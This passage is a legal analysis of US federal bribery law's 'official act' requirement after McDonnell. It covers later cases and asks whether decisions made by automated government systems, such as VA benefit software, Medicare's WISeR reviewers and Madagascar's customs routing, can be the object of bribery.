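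Williams's comments on *Parker* were also not necessary to decide a case about licence plates. He described *Parker* as one of several cases about "inappropriate influence on decisions that the government actually makes". That description does not quite fit the facts, because nobody influenced Aronson, who never made the decisions in the forged letters. It fits better if only the kind of question the employee settled matters, regardless of who was supposed to settle it.

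In the licence example, an operator who raises the applicant's score from 62 to 70 resembles Parker, because the change determines whether the applicant gets the licence. The comparison is imperfect, because Parker counterfeited a judge's decision, whereas no official was going to decide the licence application personally. If the operator instead takes money to tell the applicant how the software weighs each answer, the case is closer to *Valdes*, even if the applicant uses the information to reach 70. The natural charge would then be official-duty bribery.

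## McDonnell and the narrower official act, from 2016

After *Valdes*, federal courts still disagreed about how much of an official's work counted as an official act. Courts that relied on *Birdsall* asked what officials did by settled practice, while the D.C. Circuit asked whether the government had a question to decide. In *McDonnell*, the Supreme Court unanimously adopted a test much closer to the D.C. Circuit's. Since then, defendants have mostly used the test to challenge jury instructions or to argue that an official who pressured a colleague did not perform an official act.

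### The governor and the supplement company

Jonnie Williams was the chief executive of Star Scientific, a Virginia company that sold Anatabloc, a nutritional supplement made from a compound found in tobacco. He wanted the Food and Drug Administration to approve it as an anti-inflammatory drug, which required independent research. He hoped Virginia's public universities would run the studies and the state's Tobacco Commission would pay for them.

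Williams gave Governor Robert McDonnell and his wife, Maureen, more than $175,000 in gifts and loans. He bought Mrs McDonnell about $20,000 of designer clothes on one shopping trip, and later a Rolex, which she gave her husband for Christmas. The couple were losing money on rental properties in Virginia Beach and had a daughter's wedding to pay for. Williams testified that Mrs McDonnell offered to help him with Anatabloc and added, "I need you to help me with this financial situation."

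McDonnell introduced Williams to the state's health secretary, William Hazel, and later asked Hazel to send an aide to another meeting. He hosted a lunch at the Governor's Mansion, where Star Scientific gave university researchers free samples and eight cheques for $25,000 each to use in preparing grant proposals. In February 2012 he emailed Williams about the papers for a $50,000 loan and, a few minutes later, asked his own counsel to see him about "Anatabloc issues" at two universities. The next month he took an Anatabloc pill during a meeting about the health plan for state employees, and told the two officials present that the pills would be good for state workers.

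Williams got very little for his money. Hazel doubted the science, and his aide sent Williams what she called a "polite blow-off" email. The two health-plan officials looked the product up online and did nothing more. McDonnell had told Williams at the lunch that he had "limited decision-making power in this area". But his office still had influence. A University of Virginia employee who had never spoken to him about Anatabloc listed reasons for and against studying it, and the first reason against was political pressure from the governor.

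### A borrowed definition

A state governor is not a public official under section 201, so prosecutors used two other laws. One was honest-services fraud, a form of mail or wire fraud in which an official cheats the public of honest service by taking bribes or kickbacks. The other was the Hobbs Act, a federal extortion statute that the Supreme Court had read in 1992 to cover officials who take bribes. Both sides agreed to use section 201's definition of "official act". McDonnell therefore became the leading decision on that statute's central term, although nobody in the case was charged under it.

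The indictment listed five kinds of official act, which amounted to arranging meetings, hosting events and contacting other officials. The government argued that Congress had deliberately chosen broad words and that they covered nearly anything an official did, on any subject, including a general policy such as economic development. McDonnell replied that an official act must direct a particular outcome of a specific government decision, or pressure another official to do so. He testified that he had arranged meetings "literally thousands of times".

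The trial judge gave the jury the statutory definition but added that official acts could include acts that an official "customarily performs", including an act that was one of "a series of steps to exercise influence or achieve an end". He refused to tell jurors that merely arranging a meeting or hosting a reception was not enough. He also refused McDonnell's request to tell them that the act had to be aimed at a specific government decision, such as awarding a contract or issuing a licence. The jury convicted both McDonnells. The judge sentenced the governor to two years in prison, although prosecutors had asked for at least ten.

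### The matter

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court, divided the definition of "official act" into two requirements. Prosecutors must first identify a "question, matter, cause, suit, proceeding or controversy" that is pending, or may by law be brought, before a public official. They must then show that the official made a decision or took an action on it, or agreed to do so.

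In ordinary English, a "question" can be anything open for discussion, and a "matter" any subject of interest. Roberts read both words more narrowly because the four that follow them, "cause", "suit", "proceeding" and "controversy", all suggest a formal exercise of governmental power. Those four would also add nothing to the list if every subject an official touched were already a "question". A question or matter must therefore resemble a lawsuit, an agency's determination or a committee hearing, so a typical meeting, telephone call or event does not qualify.

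The matter must also be specific. Roberts described it as something an official can put on an agenda, track and mark as finished. The trial judge had accepted "Virginia business and economic development" as the matter, a topic that prosecutors had tied to McDonnell's campaign slogan, "Bob's for Jobs". Roberts disagreed because economic development is no more "pending" before a governor than justice is pending before a judge.

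Three narrower matters passed the test: whether researchers at any of the state universities would begin a study of Anatabloc, whether the Tobacco Commission would grant money for one, and whether the state employees' health plan would cover the product. An individual's application for a licence or a benefit would pass easily, because deciding it requires exactly the kind of determination Roberts used as a model.

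He also explained two phrases that matter when an official lacks the power to decide. The words "may by law be brought" refer to something within the specific duties of an official's position. But the matter may be pending before "any" public official, so the duties need not belong to the person who takes the bribe. This reading would help prosecutors in a case like that of Joann Parker, the Social Security clerk, but the opinion does not discuss employees who make a decision that belongs to someone else.

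### The decision or action

A governor could perform an official act by ordering a university to begin a study. The Supreme Court said that a "qualifying step" towards the final decision, such as narrowing down a list of possible research topics, would also count. Attending a meeting about the study, or saying there that the study was a good idea, would not be an official act. Roberts reasoned that the second requirement would mean nothing if everything loosely connected with a pending matter were an action "on" it.

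An official who cannot make the decision can still perform an official act by using the official position to pressure another official to perform one, or to advise another official, "knowing or intending" that the advice will form the basis for that official's own official act. Both routes require a second official who has an official act to perform.

Roberts explained *Birdsall* as a case about advice to another official, because the field officers had advised the Commissioner on a pending question, whether to grant leniency. The decision therefore remained good law, but with a narrower meaning than prosecutors had given it. Custom can still show that a task is part of an official's job, but the task is an official act only if it also meets the two requirements.

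Pressure is hard to distinguish from a mere expression of support, particularly when a governor is speaking to people who work for him. Roberts left that distinction to juries, and allowed them to treat a meeting or a call as evidence that the official had agreed to perform an official act. The agreement need not be explicit or specify how the official will carry it out. For example, a jury can find an agreement if the official accepts something of value knowing that the giver expects an official act in return.

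A properly instructed jury might therefore still have convicted McDonnell, but the actual jury may have convicted him simply for arranging meetings. The Court vacated the convictions and left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the evidence justified a second trial. The Justice Department dropped the case a few months later, so no second trial took place.

### Why the Court chose the narrow reading

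The Supreme Court gave three constitutional reasons in addition to the text. The main one concerned ordinary politics, in which officials routinely arrange meetings and make calls for constituents, some of whom have given them something. Roberts imagined a union worried about a plant closing that had once made a campaign contribution, and homeowners asking about a five-day power cut who had invited the official to a ball game. On the government's reading, the contribution or the ticket could count as the bribe, and returning the telephone call could count as the official act. Former White House lawyers from every administration from Reagan's to Obama's warned that officials would become afraid to deal with the public, and 83 former state attorneys general raised similar concerns.

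Prosecutors might never have brought such cases, but Roberts refused to interpret a criminal statute on the assumption that the government would use it responsibly. His second reason was fair notice. A person facing up to 15 years in prison should be able to tell from the statute what it forbids, and the government's interpretation had no clear limit. His third was federalism, because a vague federal crime would let federal prosecutors set standards of good government for state and local officials.

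These reasons are much stronger for governors than for most of the people section 201 covers. Constituents do not need the freedom to buy lunch for the clerk who processes their applications, and prosecuting a federal agency's staff raises no question of states' rights. But Roberts was interpreting a definition that is the same for a senator and a file clerk, so a court would still have to apply the two requirements in a technician's case, even if it found the concern about politics irrelevant there.

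### A licence-plate search in Georgia

The Eleventh Circuit applied the new definition to facts much like those of *Valdes* in *United States v. Van Buren* (2019). By the court's account, Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Cumming, Georgia, was short of money and asked Andrew Albo, a man he knew from police work, for a loan of $15,368, falsely saying it was for his son's medical bills. Albo recorded him and took the recording to the sheriff's office, and the FBI then set up a sting. Albo gave Van Buren $5,000, and later another $1,000, and asked him to find out whether a woman from a strip club was an undercover police officer. Van Buren searched a state police database for her number plate, which the FBI had invented.

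A jury convicted Van Buren of honest-services fraud and computer fraud. Both sides again took the meaning of bribery from section 201. The trial judge had told the jury that an official act required a decision or action on a question or matter, which had to be specific and involve "the formal exercise of governmental power". Van Buren had asked the judge to add a sentence comparing the matter to a lawsuit, an agency determination or a committee hearing. The judge refused because the comparison did not fit the case and would confuse the jurors, in his view.

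The Eleventh Circuit vacated the honest-services conviction because of that missing sentence. It reasoned that most people consider a lawsuit serious but do not think of a "question" or "matter" that way, so jurors needed the comparison to know how serious the matter had to be. Without it, they might have convicted Van Buren because a database search seemed official enough. The court upheld his computer-fraud conviction, but the Supreme Court read the computer-fraud statute narrowly and reversed that conviction in 2021.

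The Eleventh Circuit found the evidence sufficient for a properly instructed jury to convict and ordered a new trial, so it did not rule out that a paid search can be an official act. The majority in *Valdes*, by contrast, had thrown out the detective's conviction altogether. The facts may explain some of the difference, since Valdes mainly supplied names and addresses, while Albo wanted to know whether the police had someone working undercover, and the answer could have wrecked an investigation. Even so, the two courts seem to view a police officer's paid license plate searches differently.

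### Votes, and influence over other people's votes

In *United States v. Burnette* (2023), the same appeals court condensed *McDonnell* to a requirement of a sufficiently serious act on a sufficiently serious and "concrete" matter. Its standard example was casting a vote. John Burnette, a property developer in Tallahassee, Florida, had advised two undercover FBI agents posing as investors on how to win the help of a city commissioner, Scott Maddox. Burnette told them to pay $10,000 a month to a company that Maddox's girlfriend ran, and they sent three cheques.

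The agents said they wanted the city to annex a parcel of land called Fallschase, which would raise its value, and to delay inviting bids for another site until they were ready. Maddox might well not have voted on Fallschase. In one recorded conversation, Burnette said Maddox would not vote himself but would "make sure that the votes are enough". The trial judge therefore told the jury that it could find only three kinds of official act: voting, abstaining from a vote, or pressuring or advising another official on a matter that could come to a vote.

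Burnette argued on appeal that the instructions left out how serious the matter had to be and allowed a conviction for favourable treatment on a "not-yet-known matter". The second objection raises a real difficulty, because people who pay an official a monthly retainer may not yet know what they will need. In *McDonnell*, the Supreme Court required a focused and concrete matter but did not decide whether the parties must identify it at the time of payment. The Eleventh Circuit left the question undecided. At trial, Burnette's lawyer had agreed to part of the instruction and objected to none of it on these grounds, and Burnette could not show that any error had affected the outcome. The evidence about Fallschase and the other site was enough to uphold his convictions.

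The judge in Burnette's case told the jury which kinds of act the law recognises as official, and left it to decide whether Maddox had agreed to perform one. In *United States v. Lindberg* (2022), by contrast, the trial judge told the jury that the act in dispute was official, and the Fourth Circuit vacated a businessman's convictions for that reason.

### The Trayon White prosecution

The most recent test of the pressure route is the case of Trayon White, a member of the Council of the District of Columbia. Section 201 covers District officials, so prosecutors could charge him with bribery itself. *United States v. White* (2026), a pretrial ruling by Judge Rudolph Contreras of the federal district court in Washington, sets out the allegations. White chaired the committee that oversaw the city's youth rehabilitation agency. A businessman whose companies held violence-prevention contracts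 with that agency and another city office was secretly working with the FBI and recorded himself giving White $35,000 in cash in four payments between June and August 2024. According to the indictment, White was to receive 3 percent of the value of each contract in return for pressing the two agencies to extend them.

White pleaded not guilty and asked the judge to dismiss the indictment for failing to allege an official act. He accepted that the contracts were matters pending before public officials, but said he had no authority over them. He argued that the government could prove at most that he had attended one meeting with two city employees, where he neither gave an opinion on the contract nor pressed them to do anything.

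In May 2026 Contreras refused to dismiss the case. He reasoned that White's conduct at the meeting did not matter if White had already agreed, for money, to pressure the people who could extend the contracts. The indictment also quoted White describing what he planned to tell a senior official who hoped to be confirmed in a temporary post: "I don't know how much I can be supportive if this don't happen". White's lawyers relied on the passage in *McDonnell* about officials who merely express support. Contreras replied that a jury could interpret the remark as a threat to withhold support, and could consider such a threat a form of pressure.

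White's lawyers used his lack of authority as a defence, but Contreras reasoned that it made White's ability to influence others more important. This was one reason he let prosecutors present evidence that the same businessman had paid White $20,000 in 2019 or early 2020 to help settle an earlier contract dispute.

Another reason Contreras kept the indictment was that it charged all three bribery offences in a single count. Both sides appeared to agree that fraud bribery and official-duty bribery do not require an official act. Prosecutors linked the fraud theory to federal funding that one of the city offices received, and the duty theory to White's obligations as a council member. Contreras thought official-act bribery fitted the facts best but found that the indictment also alleged the other two.

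The trial began on 15 September 2026. While it was under way, White's lawyers again asked the judge to throw out the case, this time arguing that prosecutors had not proved an exchange of money for favours (Collins, *U.S. v. White*, 2026). The jurors could not agree, and Contreras declared a mistrial on 28 September (Associated Press, *Judge declares mistrial in DC Council member Trayon White's bribery case*, 2026). Prosecutors said that they would try White again, and they were still committed to doing so in late October (Blair, *DOJ reaffirms plans to retry DC Council member Trayon White*, 2026).

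A hung jury sets no precedent, but this one suggests that the pressure route can be hard to prove even with a recording of the cash, since jurors must also agree on what the official promised in return. Koma (2026), in *Trayon White's bribery trial ended in a hung jury. What now?*, wrote that the outcome had seemed unthinkable to the city's political class when prosecutors first released their evidence.

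### Prosecutions before and after the decision

Many lawyers expected *McDonnell* to make cases like these rare. *Re-Examining the "McDonnell Problem"* (Yancopoulos, 2022) collects their reactions. Randall Eliason, a former federal prosecutor, called the new definition "artificially narrow", and Fred Wertheimer, a campaigner on money in politics, wrote that the Court had "disarmed" the public against corruption. Gregory Gilchrist, a law professor, agreed that prosecutions would become harder but thought it was an overstatement to say that corruption law was dead.

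To test the pessimists' claim that *McDonnell* had crippled enforcement, Yancopoulos assembled 623 federal cases about the bribery of state and local officials. They came from the five federal districts that bring the most such cases, and covered the six years before and after the decision. The total number of defendants whom prosecutors charged and convicted stayed almost level after *McDonnell*, and rose in three of the five districts. Prosecutors won a slightly higher share of their cases at trial level than before, and also did better on appeal.

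This is good evidence against the strongest predictions, but it cannot show that the decision had no effect. Court records do not include the investigations that prosecutors abandoned because the official had only arranged meetings. If prosecutors dropped their weakest cases, that alone could have raised their success rate. The busiest districts also have the most experienced corruption prosecutors, so offices that bring a case only every few years may have found the new test harder to work with. The study excludes bribery of federal officials, who are the main subject of section 201.

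Prosecutors may also have changed the charges they brought. Yancopoulos found that after 2016 they used the Travel Act more often. The act punishes the use of interstate travel or communications to carry out certain crimes, including bribery under state law. She argues that charges under the Travel Act or for federal-program bribery do not necessarily require an official act. Prosecutors who suspect a federal employee can make a similar change within section 201 by charging official-duty bribery.

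## The spread of automated public decisions and where bribes went

The United States government already pays one benefit, to the families of dead veterans, in much the same way as the hypothetical licence software described earlier. Other federal systems keep a person in the process, though not always one who works for the government. Some of the best evidence on how automation affects bribery comes from a port in Madagascar, where staff appear to have sold the choice of customs inspector.

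### A benefit that software can grant alone

Dependency and Indemnity Compensation is a monthly payment to the surviving spouses, children or parents of people who died because of their military service. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began automating decisions on it in May 2020. According to the VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), the software scans documents such as the death certificate, extracts the data and applies fixed rules. If a claim meets all the rules, the software can write the decision, authorise the payment and send the letter without human involvement. It passes claims it cannot grant to staff, so only the grants are automated decisions.

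The inspector general estimated that the system made about 8,100 decisions between September 2023 and August 2024. Nearly all the decisions or letters had some legal or procedural defect, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence. At least 2 percent of the decisions led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million. In some cases the system had not verified the claimant's eligibility, or had no medical evidence linking the death to a service-related disability. The inspector general blamed flaws in the rules and warned that such errors recur until someone corrects them. A rule changed in return for a bribe would also repeat its errors until someone corrected them.

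The responsible official is the Secretary of Veterans Affairs. Federal law requires the decision letter to summarise "the evidence considered by the Secretary", although no person considers the evidence in an automated grant. The practical power lies with staff in the department's Pension and Fiduciary Service, who wrote the rules, and staff in its Office of Information and Technology, who turned them into code.

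When staff process a claim by hand, different employees gather the evidence and decide the case, and the same representative cannot both implement and authorise a decision. A briber might therefore have to corrupt two people. Individual automated grants have no such division of work. Later quality checks are also weaker for automated claims, because reviewers use a checklist that mainly covers whether the system read the data correctly and followed its requirements. They could easily miss a corrupt change to the requirements.

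The PACT Act of 2022 required the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to submit a plan for modernising its benefits technology and to describe how it would follow certain principles. These included that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that claims processors should continue to make the decisions to approve claims. The inspector general found that the VA's plan did not fully explain that software was already granting death benefits from start to finish. The VA was still using the software in October 2025.

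### Disability claims and human sign-off

Disability claims are a separate programme from the VA's automated death benefits. Robert Orifici, the department's acting deputy chief information officer, told a House subcommittee in July 2026 that "every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee," according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*.

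Software still does part of the work. An earlier VA OIG report describes a tool that summarises the medical evidence in claims about high blood pressure. Because the tool does not check every source, the employee who rates the disability must review all the evidence before deciding. Employees also use rating software that displays warnings, which they can override (VA OIG, 2026). The employee who decides the rating would therefore be the obvious person to bribe.

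However, human sign-off may not be much of a check. After one employee has prepared a disability award, a senior representative is supposed to review documents in the veteran's file before authorising it. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) concerns one such representative, who made thousands of faulty approvals. Heavy workloads could make careless approval more common. The department had about 600,000 pending claims at the time of the July hearing, and Representative Nikki Budzinski said it had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025.

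### Medicare's private reviewers

In January 2026 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65, began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It operates in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington and covers a short list of treatments with a history of fraud or overuse. One is skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds. Spending on these ranged from $143 per head in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. Doctors and suppliers can ask for approval before treatment. If they do not, their claims are reviewed before Medicare pays.

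Private technology companies carry out these reviews, one company per state. The firms that already administer Medicare claims keep their existing roles, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted. *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, gives the aim as "auto-approvals" wherever possible but does not say how many requests the software approves by itself. A clinician must review every refusal, but that clinician also works for the company. Human sign-off, as defined earlier, must come from an official, so neither the approvals nor the refusals necessarily have it. The Medicare statute nevertheless makes the Secretary of Health and Human Services responsible for the initial determination of benefits.

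The companies earn money by refusing requests that do not meet Medicare's criteria. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases the payment for a refusal before treatment on average Medicare spending on that treatment in the region, and the payment for a refusal after treatment on the amount Medicare would have paid. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. A company can receive only one payment per patient for a given treatment, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and it loses the payment if the patient or doctor wins an appeal.

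These payments are lawful because the government offers them, but they give the companies a reason to refuse too often, and most of the safeguards address that danger. A bribe would probably come from a supplier seeking an approval. The company would then lose its fee for refusing, which offers some protection, but an engineer or clinician who took the money personally might not care. Patients and doctors can appeal a refusal, but a supplier who has bought an approval has no reason to complain, so CMS's audits are the main way to discover the bribe.

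CMS also planned to introduce "gold carding" in 2026, which would temporarily exempt suppliers from review if their requests were regularly approved. A supplier who bought enough approvals might therefore qualify for the exemption.

### The White House rules on human oversight

In April 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21, which set rules for how federal agencies use AI. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights or access to government services. AI is presumed to be high-impact if agencies rely on it in this way to decide benefit claims or allocate care under public insurance. Agencies had a year to test such systems, assess their effects, monitor them and arrange human review for people who wanted to challenge a result. They had to stop using any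 system that did not comply.

None of this requires an official to approve each result. The memorandum calls for human oversight "suitable" for the use, and AI can count as high-impact whether or not a person supervises it. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive requirements in writing, and limited pilot programmes are exempt.

The definition of AI leaves a larger gap, because it excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". The VA's death-benefit software applies fixed rules, so the memorandum may not cover it unless the part that reads scanned documents counts as AI. The same definition affects the inventories of AI uses that most agencies must publish every year, so an inventory could list a program that drafts summaries for staff and omit one that grants benefits by itself.

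Whether a use of AI is high-impact also depends on what counts as a "principal basis". In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably does not meet the high-impact test, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB's list of uses it presumes to be high-impact does not include scoring bids for government contracts, but the list is not exhaustive.

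The memorandum mainly addresses errors and unfair results, but some of its requirements could also expose tampering. Agencies must monitor high-impact systems for changes after they start using them, and someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment of its effects. These checks are harder when a vendor keeps its code secret. The agency may then test the system by sending it queries, or by giving the vendor test data and receiving the results. Either test could fail to detect a bribed engineer's change if it affected only one applicant and left the test results unchanged.

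OMB issued a companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, on the same day. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government (OMB Memorandum M-25-22)* (2026), a summary on the OECD's AI policy site, describes it as guidance on responsible and cost-effective purchasing. OMB's list of memoranda, updated to late June 2026, includes both documents and no replacement for either. The only later memorandum on the list with AI in its title dates from December 2025 and concerns "unbiased AI principles".

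### Why a briber might prefer the software

Governments often hope that computers will reduce corruption, since officials with less discretion have less to sell. *Bribes for bias*, an article from the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, acknowledges this benefit but argues that AI creates new opportunities for corruption. A bribed developer can change the rules themselves, such as those for licences, permits or tax breaks, and affect millions of people, while a bribed official usually grants an exception. Complicated software also makes misconduct easier to deny, and secret code makes it harder for outsiders to find. With fewer employees handling cases, fewer people might report a bribe.

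These risks are plausible, but the article offers little evidence that anyone has bribed a developer in this way. The argument about scale also has a weakness, because an operator who lowered the passing score in the licence example would help the briber's competitors too, and the unexpected rise in licences might attract attention. A company bidding for a single contract gains nothing from a rule that helps all bidders equally. Many bribers would want a small change that helps only them, which is also likely to be harder to notice.

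Computers can also make corruption easier to find, because they record who handled each case. Economists used such records to uncover the scheme in Madagascar.

### The choice of inspector in Madagascar

*Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) examines the port of Toamasina, which collects more than three-quarters of Madagascar's non-oil customs revenue. An average of 16 inspectors worked there each year. Each oversaw about $17 million in taxes a year and earned roughly $11,000. Importers submit their declarations through licensed customs brokers, and a computer system assigns each declaration to an inspector. The system is supposed to pick the inspector on duty with the fewest declarations waiting, so that brokers cannot choose their own.

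Faster inspectors handle more declarations under this rule, but each inspector should handle about the same share of every broker's work. The researchers measured departures from this pattern for each inspector and broker over six-month periods:

excess share = (the inspector's share of that broker's declarations) − (the inspector's share of all declarations)

For example, if an inspector handles 8 percent of all declarations but 30 percent of one broker's, the excess share is 22 percentage points. Some differences arise by chance, so the researchers simulated random assignment. They generated 1,000 plausible sets of inspector workloads and, for each set, distributed every broker's declarations at random 10,000 times. They flagged an inspector-broker pair only if the inspector had received more of the broker's declarations than in 99 percent of the random distributions, and this held for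 at least 99 percent of the workload sets.

Flagged pairs accounted for 10.3 percent of declarations between January 2015 and November 2017. A second method, which allowed for work schedules and types of goods, gave 10.1 percent. The pattern was almost absent where brokers had little reason to choose an inspector. It affected none of the imports under non-taxable customs regimes, and only 1 percent of those in a trusted-trader programme under which inspectors did not check the goods.

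The suspicious declarations tended to carry higher tax rates and state unusually low prices for the goods, but the favoured inspectors cleared them faster and reported fraud less often than in comparable cases. The researchers estimated that, without the scheme, declarations not randomly assigned would have yielded 26 percent more tax on average, and the port's total tax revenue would have been 3 percent higher. In a typical six-month period, the two inspectors linked to the largest losses accounted for 55 percent of all losses. Inspectors in the scheme could look like excellent tax collectors because they received so many of the most valuable declarations.

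The port manager could reassign declarations but did so in only 6 percent of cases. The computer's initial assignments already showed most of the bias, which pointed to the IT department. An outside auditor noticed that someone was using the system's administrator account several times a day, although such accounts are normally needed only a few times a year. The auditor also saw long queues outside the office of the head of IT, a job that does not usually involve meeting customers.

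The researchers never observed a payment, but they concluded that brokers were probably bribing IT staff, the port manager or both to get the inspector they wanted. After the researchers presented their findings, the customs service suspended the head of IT and sanctioned several inspectors, which were administrative measures rather than criminal convictions.

On 18 November 2017 the customs service handed the assignment of inspectors to GasyNet, an outside company that used its own software. The suspicious pairings fell almost to zero, and tax revenue per declaration rose for the first few months. The pairings returned after about four months. Customs IT staff had found a way to switch off the automatic notices of new declarations to GasyNet, so its software never received them. GasyNet found the missing declarations by comparing its daily list with the list of those customs had cleared.

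Customs had withheld 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or about 7 percent. Some were probably withheld by accident, since switching off the notice affected everything brokers submitted during that time. But the withheld declarations went disproportionately to inspectors whom the same brokers had used unusually often before the reform. Suspicious pairings remained rare among the declarations that GasyNet did assign. Its software worked on the declarations it received, but the people who controlled which ones reached it could still sell a way around it. The researchers estimated that the port's tax revenue in this period would have been 2.6 percent higher without the bypass, a loss not much smaller than before the reform.

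Human inspectors assessed the taxes throughout the Madagascar study, so it does not show what happens when software makes the final decision. The reform was also not a controlled experiment, and the study's method would not detect bribes that importers paid to inspectors whom the computer had selected without tampering. The study does suggest that bribers may target whoever controls how a case is routed. A VA employee who could divert a doubtful claim into automatic processing, or keep it out, might similarly be able to take bribes for doing so.

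In a separate randomised trial in Madagascar's customs service, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) found that better information reduced fraud but that corruption appeared to weaken the effect. Both studies found that technology or better information can help, at least for a time, but that people with an interest in defeating it remain.

### Diella and the Albanian tender investigation

In September 2025 the Albanian government gave an AI system named Diella the title of minister and responsibility for public procurement, and promised tenders free of corruption. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) had developed Diella. Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, SPAK, are now investigating AKSHI's former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj.

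*Skandali tek AKSHI/ Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* (2026) lists the suspected offences as unequal treatment of bidders and participation in a structured criminal group. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reports that prosecutors suspect the criteria in several high-value tenders favoured particular companies. This is a different allegation from tampering with Diella, but it points to a limit on what an AI system could achieve in procurement, because software that correctly applies criteria favouring one company will favour that company too.

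On 26 August 2026 police arrested Ergys Agasi, a businessman and former environment ministry official who had been in hiding for about eight months. Prosecutors accuse him of leading a group that used methods ranging from corruption to kidnapping to control tenders linked to AKSHI, according to Gazeta Jon's *Ergys Agasi, ‘koordinatori’ me ndikim në majat e pushtetit* (2026). After a court kept Agasi in custody, fax.al's *GJKKO e la në burg, flet avokati i Ergys Agasit* reported his lawyer's statement that the kidnapping accusation no longer stood and that prosecutors had added one of passive corruption, or taking bribes. The lawyer said there was no evidence for the new charge.

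A court replaced Karçanaj's house arrest with a duty to report to prosecutors, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Abuzimi me tenderat e AKSHI-t, Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. She was still reporting twice a month in October 2026, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*. The investigation was continuing, and the accusations against her and Agasi remained unproven.

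## Whether an automated decision can be an official act

When licensing software refuses an application that no official has read, the government has clearly made a decision, but it is hard to say which official made it. No court appears to have ruled on whether such a decision can be an official act, so the arguments rely on the wording of the statute, *McDonnell*, and cases about people who took money to change government records or to change who would make a decision.

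*McDonnell* requires a specific matter that is or could be before a public official. It also requires a public official to decide or act on that matter, or agree to do so. An automated licence decision probably meets the first requirement. The second is much harder to satisfy if the software made the decision without human involvement.

### Whether the application is before an official

In the licence example, the law makes the Administrator responsible for determining applications. Whether one applicant gets a licence is a narrow question with a definite answer, and it closely resembles "a determination before an agency", one of the Supreme Court's models for a qualifying matter.

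The matter must also be "before any public official". A defendant could argue that nothing is before the Administrator, who will never see the application. People normally say that a matter is before someone who will consider it. *McDonnell* also described a pending matter as something that somebody can track and check off, and in this agency a program does both. The Administrator's responsibility is then little more than a formality, and a court might hesitate to base a prison sentence on it.

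Prosecutors have the better argument, because the statute's wording concerns an official's legal responsibility for a matter, whether or not the official personally considers it. A lawsuit is pending before a judge even if the parties settle before the judge opens the file. The Supreme Court also linked the words "may by law be brought" to "the function conferred by the authority of his office". The law gives the Administrator the function of deciding licence applications, and handing the work to software does not take it away. In *Valdes*, the D.C. Circuit described the relevant questions as those "whose answer or disposition is determined by the government", a phrase that Campaign Legal Center's *Valdes v. United States* quotes. Read naturally, the phrase covers a question that a government computer answers, although the judges were considering a detective's database searches.

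This argument works best if a statute names an official. If Congress provided that a licence "shall issue" to anyone who scores 70, nobody would have to determine anything. Prosecutors would need to find an official who could consider the application, perhaps on appeal. The problem may be uncommon, since the laws on veterans' death benefits and on Medicare make a Secretary responsible for the decision.

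### The missing decision-maker

The statutory definition does not say whose decision or action counts, but the Supreme Court wrote in *McDonnell* that "the public official must make a decision or take an action". If courts read that sentence literally, the software's refusal of the applicant who scored 62 is not an official act, because no official decided or acted.

Prosecutors could correctly answer that the Court wrote the sentence to distinguish decisions from meetings and had no reason to consider a decision made by software rather than a person. But unusual facts rarely lead lower courts to depart from a Supreme Court definition. The Eleventh Circuit, for example, vacated Nathan Van Buren's bribery-based conviction because the jury instructions left out a single comparison from *McDonnell*.

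Prosecutors could also attribute the software's result to the Administrator, who chose to rely on the software and under whose authority the agency issues or refuses licences. This makes sense in a dispute about who must answer for a wrong refusal, but less sense in bribery law, which is concerned with why an official acted. If an applicant pays an operator to change a result, the payment does not influence the Administrator.

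Attribution could also lead to different outcomes for the two sides of the bribe. The applicant who pays must intend to influence "any official act", which could include an act that the law attributes to the Administrator. The operator who takes the bribe must do so in return for being influenced "in the performance of" an official act, and the operator does not perform the Administrator's acts. A court that accepted the theory might therefore have to convict the applicant of official-act bribery and acquit the operator. No court has faced this problem, and most judges would probably try to avoid that result.

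Prosecutors may not need to prove that an automated decision is itself an official act. A briber who wants a different result usually has to get a person to do something, and that person's conduct may be an official act even if the software's decision is not. Since agreeing to perform an official act is enough, prosecutors can focus on what the official promised to do for the money.

### An offer made only to the software

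In the first route to a licence, the applicant pays no one but uses the chat interface to offer the software money, say $5,000, for a passing score. Section 201 punishes offers to a public official. Software is not an officer or employee of the United States. It arguably acts on the government's behalf, but that part of the definition covers only a "person" who does so. The Dictionary Act, which defines common words in federal statutes, defines "person" to include companies, partnerships and similar bodies as well as individuals. A computer program resembles nothing on that list. *Dixson* interpreted the definition of a public official very broadly, but only to cover more people.

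An offer made only to the software is therefore not bribery under section 201, because software is not a recipient that the statute covers. This is true even if the offer raises the applicant's score and gets them the licence. Manipulating the program may still be a crime under other laws.

The result changes if the software passes the offer on. The statute covers offers made "indirectly", and an applicant who types "tell whoever runs this that there is $5,000 in it for them" is using the software as a messenger. If an operator then reads the message, the applicant has offered a bribe to a public official, even if the operator reports it immediately. An applicant who expected only the software to process the message did not mean to offer an official anything, even if an operator later finds the message in the chat records.

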